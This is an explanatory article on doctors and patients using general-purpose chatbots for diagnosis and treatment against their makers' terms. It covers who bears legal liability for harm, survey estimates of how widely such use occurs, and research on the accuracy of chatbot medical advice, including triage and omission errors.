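# Off-label clinical use of general-purpose chatbots and who answers for the harm

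## What does off-label use of a chatbot mean?

Off-label use of a chatbot means using a general-purpose AI chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, to diagnose or treat a particular person, although its maker says it is not intended for that. Doctors do it when they type in a patient's symptoms and ask what the illness might be. Patients do it when they ask whether to keep taking a tablet, or whether a pain can wait until Monday. No regulator has cleared these chatbots for medical use, but health is one of the most common things people use them for. OpenAI reports in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT a health or wellness question each week. Some of the answers will be wrong, and some of the people who act on them will be harmed. Responsibility could fall on the company that trained the model, the hospital or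 app company that deployed it, the clinician, or the patient.

### The term in medicine

The term "off-label" comes from drug regulation. Before a company can sell a new medicine in the United States, it must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective for particular uses. The FDA considers a drug safe for a use if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. The drug's labelling lists the approved uses, along with instructions and warnings, and a doctor who prescribes the drug in some other way prescribes it off-label. The FDA's patient guide, *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, gives three examples: a doctor may prescribe a cancer drug for a different cancer, a liquid where the FDA approved a capsule, or two tablets a day where it approved one. Pharmacy Times (2004) also applies the term to medical devices.

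Off-label prescribing is legal and ordinary. The US Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* explains that the FDA controls which drugs a company may sell but has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine. A doctor may therefore prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose if she judges that it suits her patient, though the labelling will have no dosing advice or interaction warnings for that purpose. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, distinguishes off-label use from research because the doctor's aim is to treat the patient.

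### An analogy, and where it breaks

A chatbot's closest equivalent to a label is the contract its user accepts. OpenAI writes in clause 9 of its *Service terms* (2026) that it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), which bind individual users, also forbid using output about a person to make medical or other important decisions about that person. Google tells users in its *Terms of Service* (2026) not to rely on its services for medical advice, and repeats the warning for its chatbot on the help page *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*.

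Anthropic's *Usage Policy* classes medical recommendations as high-risk but permits them if a qualified person reviews them before anyone relies on them. The reviewer must hold a licence where the law requires one, and remains responsible for the recommendation. The patient must also be told that AI was involved. So a doctor who asks Claude for possible diagnoses, checks them against her own judgement and tells the patient she used it complies with Anthropic's policy, but the same doctor using an ordinary ChatGPT account breaks OpenAI's terms.

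"Off-label" is a fairly loose analogy, because a chatbot has no approved medical label to depart from. An FDA label records what a regulator concluded from the evidence, whereas a company writes its chatbot's terms itself and can change them. OpenAI last updated its service terms on 13 November 2026, and a new version of its usage policies took effect a week later. A drug used off-label has also passed review for some purpose, so the doctor already knows a good deal about its doses and side effects. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have not passed such a review for any medical purpose. A general chatbot used in clinical care is therefore closer to an unapproved product than to an approved product in an unapproved use.

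Off-label chatbot use also differs from off-label prescribing in who decides. The FDA tolerates off-label prescribing because a professional makes a judgement about the patient, and patients can get prescription drugs only through such a professional. Anyone can use ChatGPT without one, so when a patient asks it about her own tablets, the safeguard that makes off-label prescribing acceptable is missing.

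The comparison is still useful because in both cases a maker names the purposes it stands behind, and people go beyond them, often for sensible reasons, without a regulator having checked the result. The stated purpose also carries legal weight in both cases. Anil, Maramba and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, note that a patient-facing model probably counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to inform diagnosis or treatment, but may fall outside device law if it is meant for general health information. Chua, McMahon and Kos (2026), in *Shadow AI in Consumer Health*, see a paradox in companies keeping their chatbots out of device review by disclaiming medical advice, while consumers use them for purposes that would normally require that review.

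### Where clinical use begins

Clinical use means use that informs the diagnosis or treatment of a particular person. A woman who takes a blood thinner and asks a chatbot whether to stop the tablets before having a tooth out is using it clinically, because she is asking for a decision about her own treatment. The definition excludes requests for general health information, such as how blood thinners work.

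Anthropic draws its boundary in much the same place. Its list of medical recommendations includes diagnosing a condition and starting, stopping or adjusting a medication. The list excludes explaining how a condition or treatment works, unless the explanation is applied to an individual's circumstances, and helping someone understand a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given. A patient who pastes in her discharge letter and asks what "atrial fibrillation" means is therefore within the boundary, but she crosses it, perhaps without noticing, if she then asks in the same conversation whether she really needs the tablets.

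For doctors, clinical use means using a chatbot for patient care rather than paperwork. Drafting a referral letter or a request for an insurer to approve a treatment is paperwork. A doctor who enters a patient's age, symptoms and blood results and asks for a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain them, is using the chatbot clinically, even if the list only confirms what she already thought. A summary of a long medical record starts as paperwork but becomes clinical use if a colleague treats the patient from the summary alone. An allergy the chatbot left out can then do as much damage as a wrong diagnosis.

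Test results are harder to classify. OpenAI presents help with understanding recent results as a main purpose of ChatGPT Health, its consumer version, but states in the same announcement that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment. Anthropic counts interpreting a person's test results as a medical recommendation when the interpretation is used to judge urgency, make a diagnosis or plan treatment. A chatbot that tells a patient her potassium is slightly above the laboratory's range is only restating a result, but she usually wants to know whether to worry, and telling her not to is a clinical judgement.

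### Clinical tools and health versions

"Off-label" does not fit a clinician's ordinary use of a product built for clinical work. OpenEvidence, a US company, says in its *Network Terms of Use* (2025) that it intends its platform for healthcare professionals. In its app-store listing, it describes the product as clinical decision support, software that gives information or recommendations about a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Users need a National Provider Identifier, the number that identifies a US clinician.

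Developers of general chatbots now also sell or give away health versions. OpenAI has three with confusingly similar names. It launched two in January 2026 and later added the third, which Fierce Healthcare covered in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool*.

| Product | Whom it is for | What the company writes about medical use |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (ordinary version) | Anyone | Not for diagnosis or treatment |
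| ChatGPT Health | Consumers, who can connect their medical records | Supports medical care; not for diagnosis or treatment |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | Individual US clinicians, after a licence check | Supports clinical work; the clinician stays responsible for every care decision |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | Hospitals and other organisations | Staff must verify output and must not use it to analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings |
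| OpenEvidence | Health professionals | Clinical decision support with cited sources |

The clinician version of ChatGPT seems inconsistent with clause 9. On the help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, OpenAI lists "reasoning through differentials" among the common ways to use it, and a differential is a step in making a diagnosis. Clause 9 makes no exception for this product. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the clinician makes the diagnosis and the software only supports her, as textbooks always have. But this means the same question from the same doctor can be a use OpenAI advertises or one it disclaims, depending on which version of ChatGPT she has open.

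Patients get no such permission, even in the health versions. In *Health Care Without the Hospital*, the law firm Epstein Becker Green describes similar consumer features in Claude, which subscribers can connect to their laboratory results, wearable devices and health records. The firm notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both say their products are not for diagnosis or treatment. A patient who asks ChatGPT Health whether to stop a drug is therefore using it off-label, even though OpenAI designed it for health questions.

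### Who might have to answer

Four parties recur in these cases. The developer is the company that trains the model and offers the chatbot, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The deployer is an organisation that makes the model available to others, such as a hospital that gives its staff access or a company that builds a health app on the model. The clinician is the licensed professional who treats the patient, for example a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. The patient is the person whose health is at stake, and is often the one using the chatbot.

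Few cases involve all four. A man who consults ChatGPT at home about his chest pain deals only with the developer. If he uses a symptom app that runs on the same model, there is also a deployer between him and the developer, and its duties differ from his. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) bar people from building or offering tools that give others tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. That rule applies to the app company but not to the man, who isn't offering anything to others.

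When a doctor consults a chatbot on her own phone without her hospital's approval, the hospital is involved as her employer even though it never chose the tool. AI tools that staff use at work without their employer's approval are usually called shadow AI. Chua and colleagues extend the term to consumers' use of chatbots outside any health system's oversight. They argue that a "liability gap" has opened there, because companies promote chatbots for health while users bear almost all the risk of errors.

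Answering for harm can mean paying compensation, when the injured person or their family brings a civil claim and a court or settlement sets the amount. It can also mean professional discipline. A licensing board decides whether a clinician is fit to practise, and it can reprimand her, restrict her work or take away her licence, even if no patient was harmed. These boards have no authority over a developer as a developer, since a software company has no medical licence. Moral blame requires no institution. It depends on what people knew, what they could have done and what they had reason to expect, and it doesn't always match legal liability. A court may order a blameless company to pay, and a person who behaved badly may owe nothing because, by luck, nobody was hurt.

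### Negligence and strict liability

Most claims against clinicians are for negligence, and the injured person has to prove four things, normally by showing that each is more likely than not. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot for the dose of methotrexate, a rheumatoid arthritis drug that patients take once a week. The chatbot gives the weekly dose as a daily one, the doctor prescribes it, and the patient's bone marrow fails.

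The patient must show that the doctor owed her a duty of reasonable care, which is rarely disputed when she is the doctor's own patient. She must show a breach, meaning that the doctor fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful clinician would have done in the same situation. Here she would argue that a careful doctor knows the drug's weekly schedule or looks it up before signing. She must show causation, meaning that the breach led to the injury, which would not have happened without it. The claim may fail on this point if her bone marrow was already failing from another disease. She must also show damage, meaning an actual loss. If the pharmacist spots the error before she swallows a tablet, she has no negligence claim, however careless the prescription was, though a licensing board could still investigate.

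The same four parts apply to a hospital, an app company or a developer, but duty is much more open to argument because a company that trains a model may never have heard of the doctor or her patient.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Its best-known form is product liability, a maker's legal responsibility for injuries that a defective product causes. If a factory fault puts ten times the right dose into one batch of tablets, and no reasonable inspection would have found it, a negligence claim against the manufacturer fails because the manufacturer was careful. A strict liability claim can succeed because the patient has to prove only that the tablets were defective and that the defect injured her. The rationale is that the company that profits from a product, and can insure against its failures, should pay for the injuries that happen despite its care.

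That picture fits faulty batches best. When a complaint is about a product's design or warnings, many American courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design or given a clearer warning, which is close to a negligence test. A chatbot's mistakes seldom resemble faulty batches. The model that gave the wrong methotrexate dose was the same one other users consulted that day, and it was working as built. A claim against the developer would therefore probably have to challenge the design or the warnings, and the court would first have to accept that a chatbot is a product.

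## How many clinicians and patients use general chatbots for care?

About a quarter of American adults have used a chatbot to work out what is causing their symptoms. The share of clinicians who use one on their patients' cases is much harder to estimate. At one Atlanta hospital in 2025, 7% of surveyed clinicians named ChatGPT as the AI tool they used in clinical work. In a poll of physicians in seven countries the following spring, 83% used it. Both numbers may well be accurate, because the pollsters asked different people different questions. But few surveys measure whether someone used a general-purpose chatbot to diagnose or treat a particular person, which matters most for deciding who is responsible for harm.

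### What doctors mean by "using AI"

The most quoted figure for doctors is 81%, from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, reported it on the association's news site as a "use rate", but it is a rate of "awareness or use". The association showed physicians a list of 17 tasks and asked which ones they currently do with AI. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% chose at least one. The association reached 81% by adding another 9% who didn't know which AI tools their practice offered.

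So 72% is the better figure for use, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023 on the same basis. The association added two tasks to the list in 2026, which may explain a little of the rise but not most of it.

The association asked about tasks rather than products, so even the 72% doesn't measure chatbot use. The most common task was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%), followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%). Only 17% used AI for "assistive diagnosis", which could include both a radiologist whose scanner software flags possible tumours and a family doctor who asks Gemini about a rash.

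Many doctors who say they use AI mean an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* reports that 14% of 1,003 UK general practitioners (GPs) used a scribe in August 2025. The same summer, the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, and the Royal College of General Practitioners surveyed 2,108 UK GPs and found that 28% used any AI tools in their clinical practice. If the two samples are comparable, about half of the GPs who used AI had a scribe.

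Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* is unusual in separating tools by who supplied them. Of all the GPs, 13% used only tools that their practice provided, 11% used only tools they had found themselves, and 4% used both. The 11% is the closest these surveys come to measuring shadow AI, though some of those GPs may have had their practice's approval. Among the GPs who used AI, 57% used it for notes and documentation and 28% used it to support clinical decisions, equivalent to 8% of all GPs. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) compares that 8% with the public's estimate, which was typically 39%.

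### Which tool, and who answered

*Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* reports that 205 of 1,006 GPs (20%) who answered an online questionnaire in 2024 had ever used ChatGPT, Bing AI, Google's Bard or something similar in any aspect of clinical practice, and 16% had used ChatGPT. Charlotte Blease of Uppsala University and her colleagues surveyed another 1,005 GPs in January 2025, and 25% reported using generative AI. Of those users, 35% had used it to write up notes after appointments, 27% to suggest a differential diagnosis and 24% to ask about treatment options.

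These are "ever used" or loosely worded figures, so a GP who tried ChatGPT once may count the same as one who uses it for every third patient. The question used in the series has also changed. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Adoption and the Future of the Primary Care Profession*, Blease, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) ask GPs whether they have ever purposely used a generative AI tool, and now expressly include ambient scribes. A GP who has used only a scribe therefore counts as a user, so a rise since 2025 would not show that more GPs consult chatbots.

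The gap between 7% and 83% for ChatGPT comes largely from how the pollsters asked about products. Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, in *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, sent a questionnaire to all 70 clinicians who look after ward patients at a large Atlanta hospital, and 54 replied in August and September 2025. The hospital had not endorsed any AI tool, yet 36 of the 54 respondents (67%) used one. Twenty-eight named OpenEvidence, a clinical decision support product, and four (7%) named ChatGPT. Each clinician could give one answer, so someone who used OpenEvidence most days and ChatGPT occasionally would appear only as an OpenEvidence user.

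The 83% figure for ChatGPT comes from a March 2026 poll of 1,165 physicians in the US, UK, Canada, China, Germany, France and Italy, which EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* summarises for drug-company marketers. Of those polled, 92% used generative AI in their clinical practice. Physicians could name several products, and half used Gemini, while 36% used OpenEvidence. EMARKETER warns that the ChatGPT figure could include the newer versions for clinicians, so it may mix use that OpenAI permits with use that breaks its terms. EMARKETER does not name the polling firm or explain how the firm found the physicians.

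Recruitment probably matters almost as much as wording. The British series recruited GPs through Doctors.net.uk, a website for doctors, and filled a quota of about 1,000. Doctors who answer online questionnaires about chatbots may be keener on them than their colleagues are. Nuffield Trust put its questions into the Royal College's general annual survey, which should attract fewer enthusiasts. Bagla and colleagues avoided much of the problem by approaching everybody and getting 77% to reply, but their survey covered only one hospital.

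Companies that sell AI to doctors also publish surveys. Doximity's *State of AI in Medicine 2026* (2026) reports that 54% of 3,151 US physicians use AI in their practice. Doximity, an online network for doctors, surveyed its own members and acknowledges that the findings may not hold for physicians in general. The trend is more useful than the total because Doximity approached members the same way both times. The share using AI rose from 47% in spring 2025 to 63% the following winter. Lagonsin (2026), in *Nine in 10 NHS staff use AI in their work, survey says*, covers a poll of 1,000 staff commissioned by Heidi, which sells an AI scribe. Nine in ten is more than three times the share Nuffield Trust found among GPs a year earlier. Growth and the wider mix of staff may explain some of the difference, but the sponsor is a reason for caution.

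### Patients

*Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) describes a clear case of clinical use. Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old Texan who takes weight-loss injections, uses ChatGPT instead of calling her doctor to find out whether a symptom is serious.

The share of US adults who get health information from AI chatbots ranges from 7% to about 40%, depending on how often they must do so to be counted. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,111 US adults in October 2025 for *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (2026). It found that 7% used chatbots this way often or extremely often, and 22% at least sometimes. EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* reports from the same survey that 59% never did, so about four in ten did so at least rarely.

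Other polls fall between those extremes. In late winter, the US health policy organisation KFF (2026) asked about use in the past year. In a second poll in May, KFF (2026) asked about regular use and found that the share using AI for health at least monthly had risen from 17% two years earlier. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports a survey by the polling company Gallup and the non-profit West Health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) presents a newer Pew survey, which listed eight reasons for asking a chatbot about health and counted anyone who had ever done so for at least one of them.

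| Poll | Who and when | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raynes and Maese | Over 5,500 US adults, October to December 2025 | AI for health information or advice in the past 30 days | 25% |
| KFF, first poll | 1,343 US adults, February to March 2026 | AI for physical or mental health in the past year | 32% |
| KFF, second poll | 2,480 US adults, May 2026 | AI for health at least once a month | 29% |
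| Kikuchi and colleagues | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | Chatbot ever, for any of eight health reasons | 34% |
| King's College London | 2,093 UK adults, March 2026 | Chatbot for health advice in addition to a GP or the National Health Service (NHS) | 25% |
| King's College London | Same | Chatbot for health advice instead of a GP or the NHS | 15% |

The American polls are more consistent than they look, because the share of people who use chatbots in a month should be lower than the share who do so in a year. The pollsters recruited respondents at random, mostly from postal addresses. That is a stronger method than the one King's College London used, which was to weight an online panel to match the population.

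The term "AI" is ambiguous for patients too. Among the recent users in the Gallup survey, 61% had used a conversational system such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and 55% had read the AI summaries that appear in web searches. Many had evidently done both. Someone who searches for "chest pain left side" and reads the AI summary has received AI advice, perhaps without wanting any, but has not used a chatbot.

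People often report using AI for clinical tasks. In KFF's first poll, 27% of all adults had used AI in the past year to look up symptoms or general information about a condition, 19% to explain test results or a diagnosis, and 16% to help decide whether to seek care. Thirteen per cent had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes.

OpenAI's count of more than 230 million people a week is worldwide and includes wellness questions, so someone asking how to sleep better may count alongside someone asking about a lump. Unlike polls, it doesn't depend on people's memories, but outsiders can't check it. The same applies to OpenEvidence's estimate, cited by O'Reilly, that 40% of US doctors use its product every day.

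Doctors hear about only some of their patients' AI use. In the AMA's survey, 30% of physicians thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them about it, and 29% had never had a patient mention it. Clinicians can't correct a chatbot's advice if they don't know that their patient received it.

### Why people ask

In KFF's first poll, the most common reason for using AI for health was speed, with 65% of users giving quick or immediate information as a major reason. Forty-one per cent wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician, 36% felt more comfortable asking in private, and 28% had received test results before they could discuss them with anyone. Swenson and Sanders describe Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week and uses ChatGPT and Copilot to decide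 whether an ailment is worth taking time off for.

Fewer people cite cost or the lack of a doctor, but these reasons are more common in some groups. In the same poll, 19% of users said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a clinician, and 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular clinician or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% gave the second reason. Raynes and Maese report that 32% of recent users in households earning less than $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more.

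Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. Better-off users mostly ask because it is convenient, while poorer users are more likely to have no good alternative. That difference will matter in deciding how far a patient is to blame for relying on a chatbot's answer.

British users have similar motives, although the NHS charges them nothing to see a GP. In a King's College London survey that let people choose up to three reasons, the most common were convenience (46%) and curiosity (45%), while 39% weren't sure their problem was serious enough for a GP. A quarter said they had been waiting too long for NHS services, and only 11% mentioned the cost of private care.

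### Asking a chatbot and not seeing a clinician

In the Gallup survey, 59% of recent users had researched something with a chatbot before seeing a doctor, and 56% had done so afterwards. But KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 42% of those who asked about their physical health, and 58% of those who asked about their mental health, did not follow up with a doctor or other health professional.

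KFF did not ask whether people needed a clinician, and many questions, such as whether to take ibuprofen with food, don't require one. The poll therefore doesn't show how many of the people who never followed up were sensibly reassured and how many should have gone to an emergency department.

Two other surveys asked whether AI had led people to forgo professional care. In West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, 14% of recent users said there had been a time when they didn't see a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of information from AI. In Britain, 21% of those who had used a chatbot for health advice had at some time decided against seeking professional care because of an answer it gave.

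Raynes and Maese project their 14% to 14 million American adults, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their poll. West Health (2026) reports that over 66 million people used AI for health, and 14% of that is about 9 million. The researchers seem to have asked a wider group than the quarter of respondents who had used AI for health that month, since the question went to 2,407 people, more than two-fifths of everyone polled. Either estimate amounts to millions of people in a single month. Respondents gave their own reasons for staying at home, though, and some might have stayed at home anyway.

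### Clinical use of general chatbots alone

Probably between a quarter and about a third of American adults have used a chatbot clinically as patients. Kikuchi and colleagues asked specifically about AI chatbots, and 25% of adults had used one to figure out what was causing symptoms, which is an attempt at diagnosis. The upper limit is the 34% who had used one for any of the eight reasons in the survey. The survey doesn't separate ordinary ChatGPT from ChatGPT Health, but this hardly matters for patients because OpenAI disclaims diagnosis and treatment in both.

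Estimating monthly use takes more guesswork. If 61% of West Health's 66 million people used a general chatbot, that is about 40 million. Raynes and Maese found that 58% of recent users had asked about physical symptoms. If that share also holds for chatbot users, around 23 million American adults asked a chatbot about symptoms in a given month at the end of 2025. Some of those questions will have been general, but the estimate leaves out people who asked only about their medicines or test results.

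The evidence on clinicians is thinner, and the best of it is at least a year old. In the January 2025 survey of GPs, between 7% and 13% of all GPs had asked a chatbot about diagnosis or treatment, depending on how far the two groups overlap. Nuffield Trust's figure for using any kind of AI in clinical decisions was 8%. At the Atlanta hospital, six of the 54 clinicians (11%) named ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot as their tool, and nearly all the AI users there had asked for differential diagnoses. So about one clinician in ten in these samples used a general chatbot on patients' cases in 2025.

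That is probably too low for the end of 2026, given how fast use has grown since. In the seven-country poll, 83% of physicians used ChatGPT. If 28% of them sought help with clinical decisions, as Nuffield Trust's GPs who use AI did, about 23% of physicians would be using ChatGPT clinically. If 86% asked it for differentials, as the Atlanta clinicians who use AI did, the share would be about 71%. The 28% figure is probably an underestimate for chatbot users, because Nuffield Trust's AI users include GPs who used only an AI scribe. The 86% figure comes mostly from people using OpenEvidence, a product built for such questions. One in four is a cautious guess, but it includes an unknown share of physicians using the clinician versions of ChatGPT, which is not off-label use.

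## How good is the care when people rely on a chatbot?

Given a complete written case, the best general-purpose chatbots now do as well as doctors or better, but people who consult a chatbot get much less out of it. Researchers have measured how well a model answers alone, how well patients do with its help and how well clinicians do with its help, and a high score on one doesn't predict a high score on the others. Models also change faster than researchers can study them, so much of the evidence on patients and doctors concerns GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced.

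### Patients with a chatbot

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published the main trial of how the public fares with chatbots, led by the University of Oxford. Doctors helped the researchers write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. The researchers first gave the full scenarios to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. According to Tuoi Tre News' *AI no better than other methods for patients seeking medical advice*, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance or going to the doctor, in only 56.3%.

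The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain and asked them what was wrong and what they would do. Three groups were each given one of the models. The fourth, the control group, could use anything else, and most people used a search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. People with a chatbot identified the condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action about 45% of the time, according to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*. Neither result was better than the control group's.

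The two losses have different causes. Accuracy in naming the condition was about 60 percentage points lower when people used the model than when the model worked alone, so nearly all the errors came from the interaction between person and model. Accuracy in deciding what to do fell by only about 11 points, because the models alone were already wrong in more than four cases in ten. Even a participant who gave the model every detail and followed its advice exactly would often have gone to the wrong place.

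One scenario concerned a young man with a severe headache after a night out with friends. Suppose the cause is a bleed on the brain. Information can drop out at several points before he reaches a hospital:

1. He decides what to mention. He may type that he has a terrible headache after drinking and leave out that it came on within seconds, because he doesn't know that this matters. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap", since benchmarks start from a case that somebody has already put into medical order.
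2. He chooses his words. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that slight changes in wording sometimes changed the chatbots' advice dramatically.
3. The chatbot replies. It could recover the missing detail by asking how fast the pain came on. If it answers at once, a hangover is a reasonable answer to what he typed.
4. He interprets the reply. If it lists dehydration, migraine and a haemorrhage, he may settle on the one he already believed.

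A simulation supports the idea that much of the damage happens early. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 exam cases, with software playing the patient. Receiving a case over a conversation instead of all at once changed each model's accuracy by no more than six points. Accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patient's account was biased. Conversation itself seems to have little effect on accuracy if the patient's account is sound.

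The Oxford participants were healthy volunteers working from a script, so they may have tried less hard than patients in pain. They also had the relevant facts in front of them, which a real patient may not. The age of the models is a bigger problem. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* points out that all three were out of date by the time the results appeared. Newer models may ask better questions, but nobody seems to have repeated the trial with human participants on the models of 2026 yet.

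### Emergencies

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care, and undertriage means rating a case as less urgent than it is. A team at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health's triage within weeks of the product's launch (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They used 60 short written cases, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. Three physicians decided the right answers on a four-step scale, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

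ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), advising a doctor's appointment within 24 to 48 hours. It also rated 65% of the cases that needed only home care as more urgent than they were, but sent none of them to an emergency department.

The 52% failure rate is less general than it looks, because it rests on four vignettes about two conditions. These were an asthma attack that a rescue inhaler had not relieved and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses undertriaged the patient. It seems to recognise textbook emergencies but struggle when the danger depends on how a condition will develop.

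Ramaswamy and colleagues also report that reassurance from family or friends changed the advice, with the share of answers that shifted rising from 3.3% to 13.3%. The odds ratio was 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which is larger than this fourfold increase probably because the analysis compared each vignette with its own other versions. The effect appeared only in borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either of two adjacent levels of urgency, and 30 of the 32 answers that shifted after reassurance stayed within the accepted range. Of the 40 shifts with and without reassurance, 21 were towards less urgent care.

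The test also exposed a fault in OpenAI's crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline. In one case, a man had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal blood results to the same account.

Some of the undertriage may have come from the test itself. The Mount Sinai prompts required a single letter from A to D and banned clarifying questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) put the same 60 vignettes to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia, where they work. On the four emergency vignettes, the result depended heavily on the format.

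| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergency answers scored as undertriage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | One letter only | 21% |

Every free-text answer to the rewritten cases that was scored as undertriage told the patient to be seen that day. Most of the advice was conditional, for example to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high. The scorers had to fit this advice onto a scale with no step between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now". A physician on the team rated 20 of 23 sampled answers safe, and disagreed with Mount Sinai's view that the asthma cases had to go to an emergency department.

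So it would be wrong to conclude that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. The newer models still did badly on asthma when the vignette gave only symptoms. They sent that patient straight to the emergency department in four of 12 runs with the original prompt, and in none of the runs where they replied in free text to the patient's own words. Conditional advice also leaves the patient to work out whether it applies. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey in which 36% of adults had basic or lower health literacy, and some of them will find it hard to act on a ketone threshold.

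### What the answers leave out

A chatbot can give advice that is correct in every line and still dangerous because it leaves something out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that a team mostly from Stanford and Harvard built to measure this. The team started from 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, with details altered to protect patients. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions for the harm that taking or omitting each one would cause. For a urinary infection, a doctor might do harm by prescribing an opioid, or by failing to tell the patient which symptoms should bring her back.

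The current version covers 20 recent models and four clinical tools that search the medical literature. The team tested most of them in May and June 2026. If a clinician had followed the advice exactly, it could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools made fewer errors than the general models, which is some evidence against using an ordinary chatbot when a specialised tool is available.

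The scoring was strict, and the grading software often counted an action as missing if the model had implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a competent doctor might add without prompting. The percentages therefore describe what could happen if somebody treated the answer as a complete plan. Patients are more likely than doctors to make that mistake, because an incomplete answer reads as fluently as a full one and patients usually don't know what a complete plan looks like.

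### Doctors with a chatbot

The early trials were disappointing. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) randomised 50 US physicians in late 2023 to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, using a prompt the researchers had refined in advance.

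Results were better on treatment decisions. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians worked through five cases about managing patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with GPT-5.4, a 2026 model. They gave 101 US generalist physicians six specialist-level cases each, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. The physicians wrote better plans when AI was allowed, but still scored below many of the models working alone. Those who used the chatbot exchanged an average of only 1.8 rounds of messages with it and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added every suggestion GPT-5.4 gave them, their plans would have scored higher than both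 the ones they wrote and the model's. But the scoring rewards thoroughness, and a doctor may reasonably leave out a recommendation she considers minor.

Less experienced clinicians seem to gain the most from language models. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial of 68 students, those with a model picked the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, versus 32.4% for those without. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that models' suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists.

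### When the chatbot is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. It matters because every developer that permits clinical use relies on a professional to catch the chatbot's errors.

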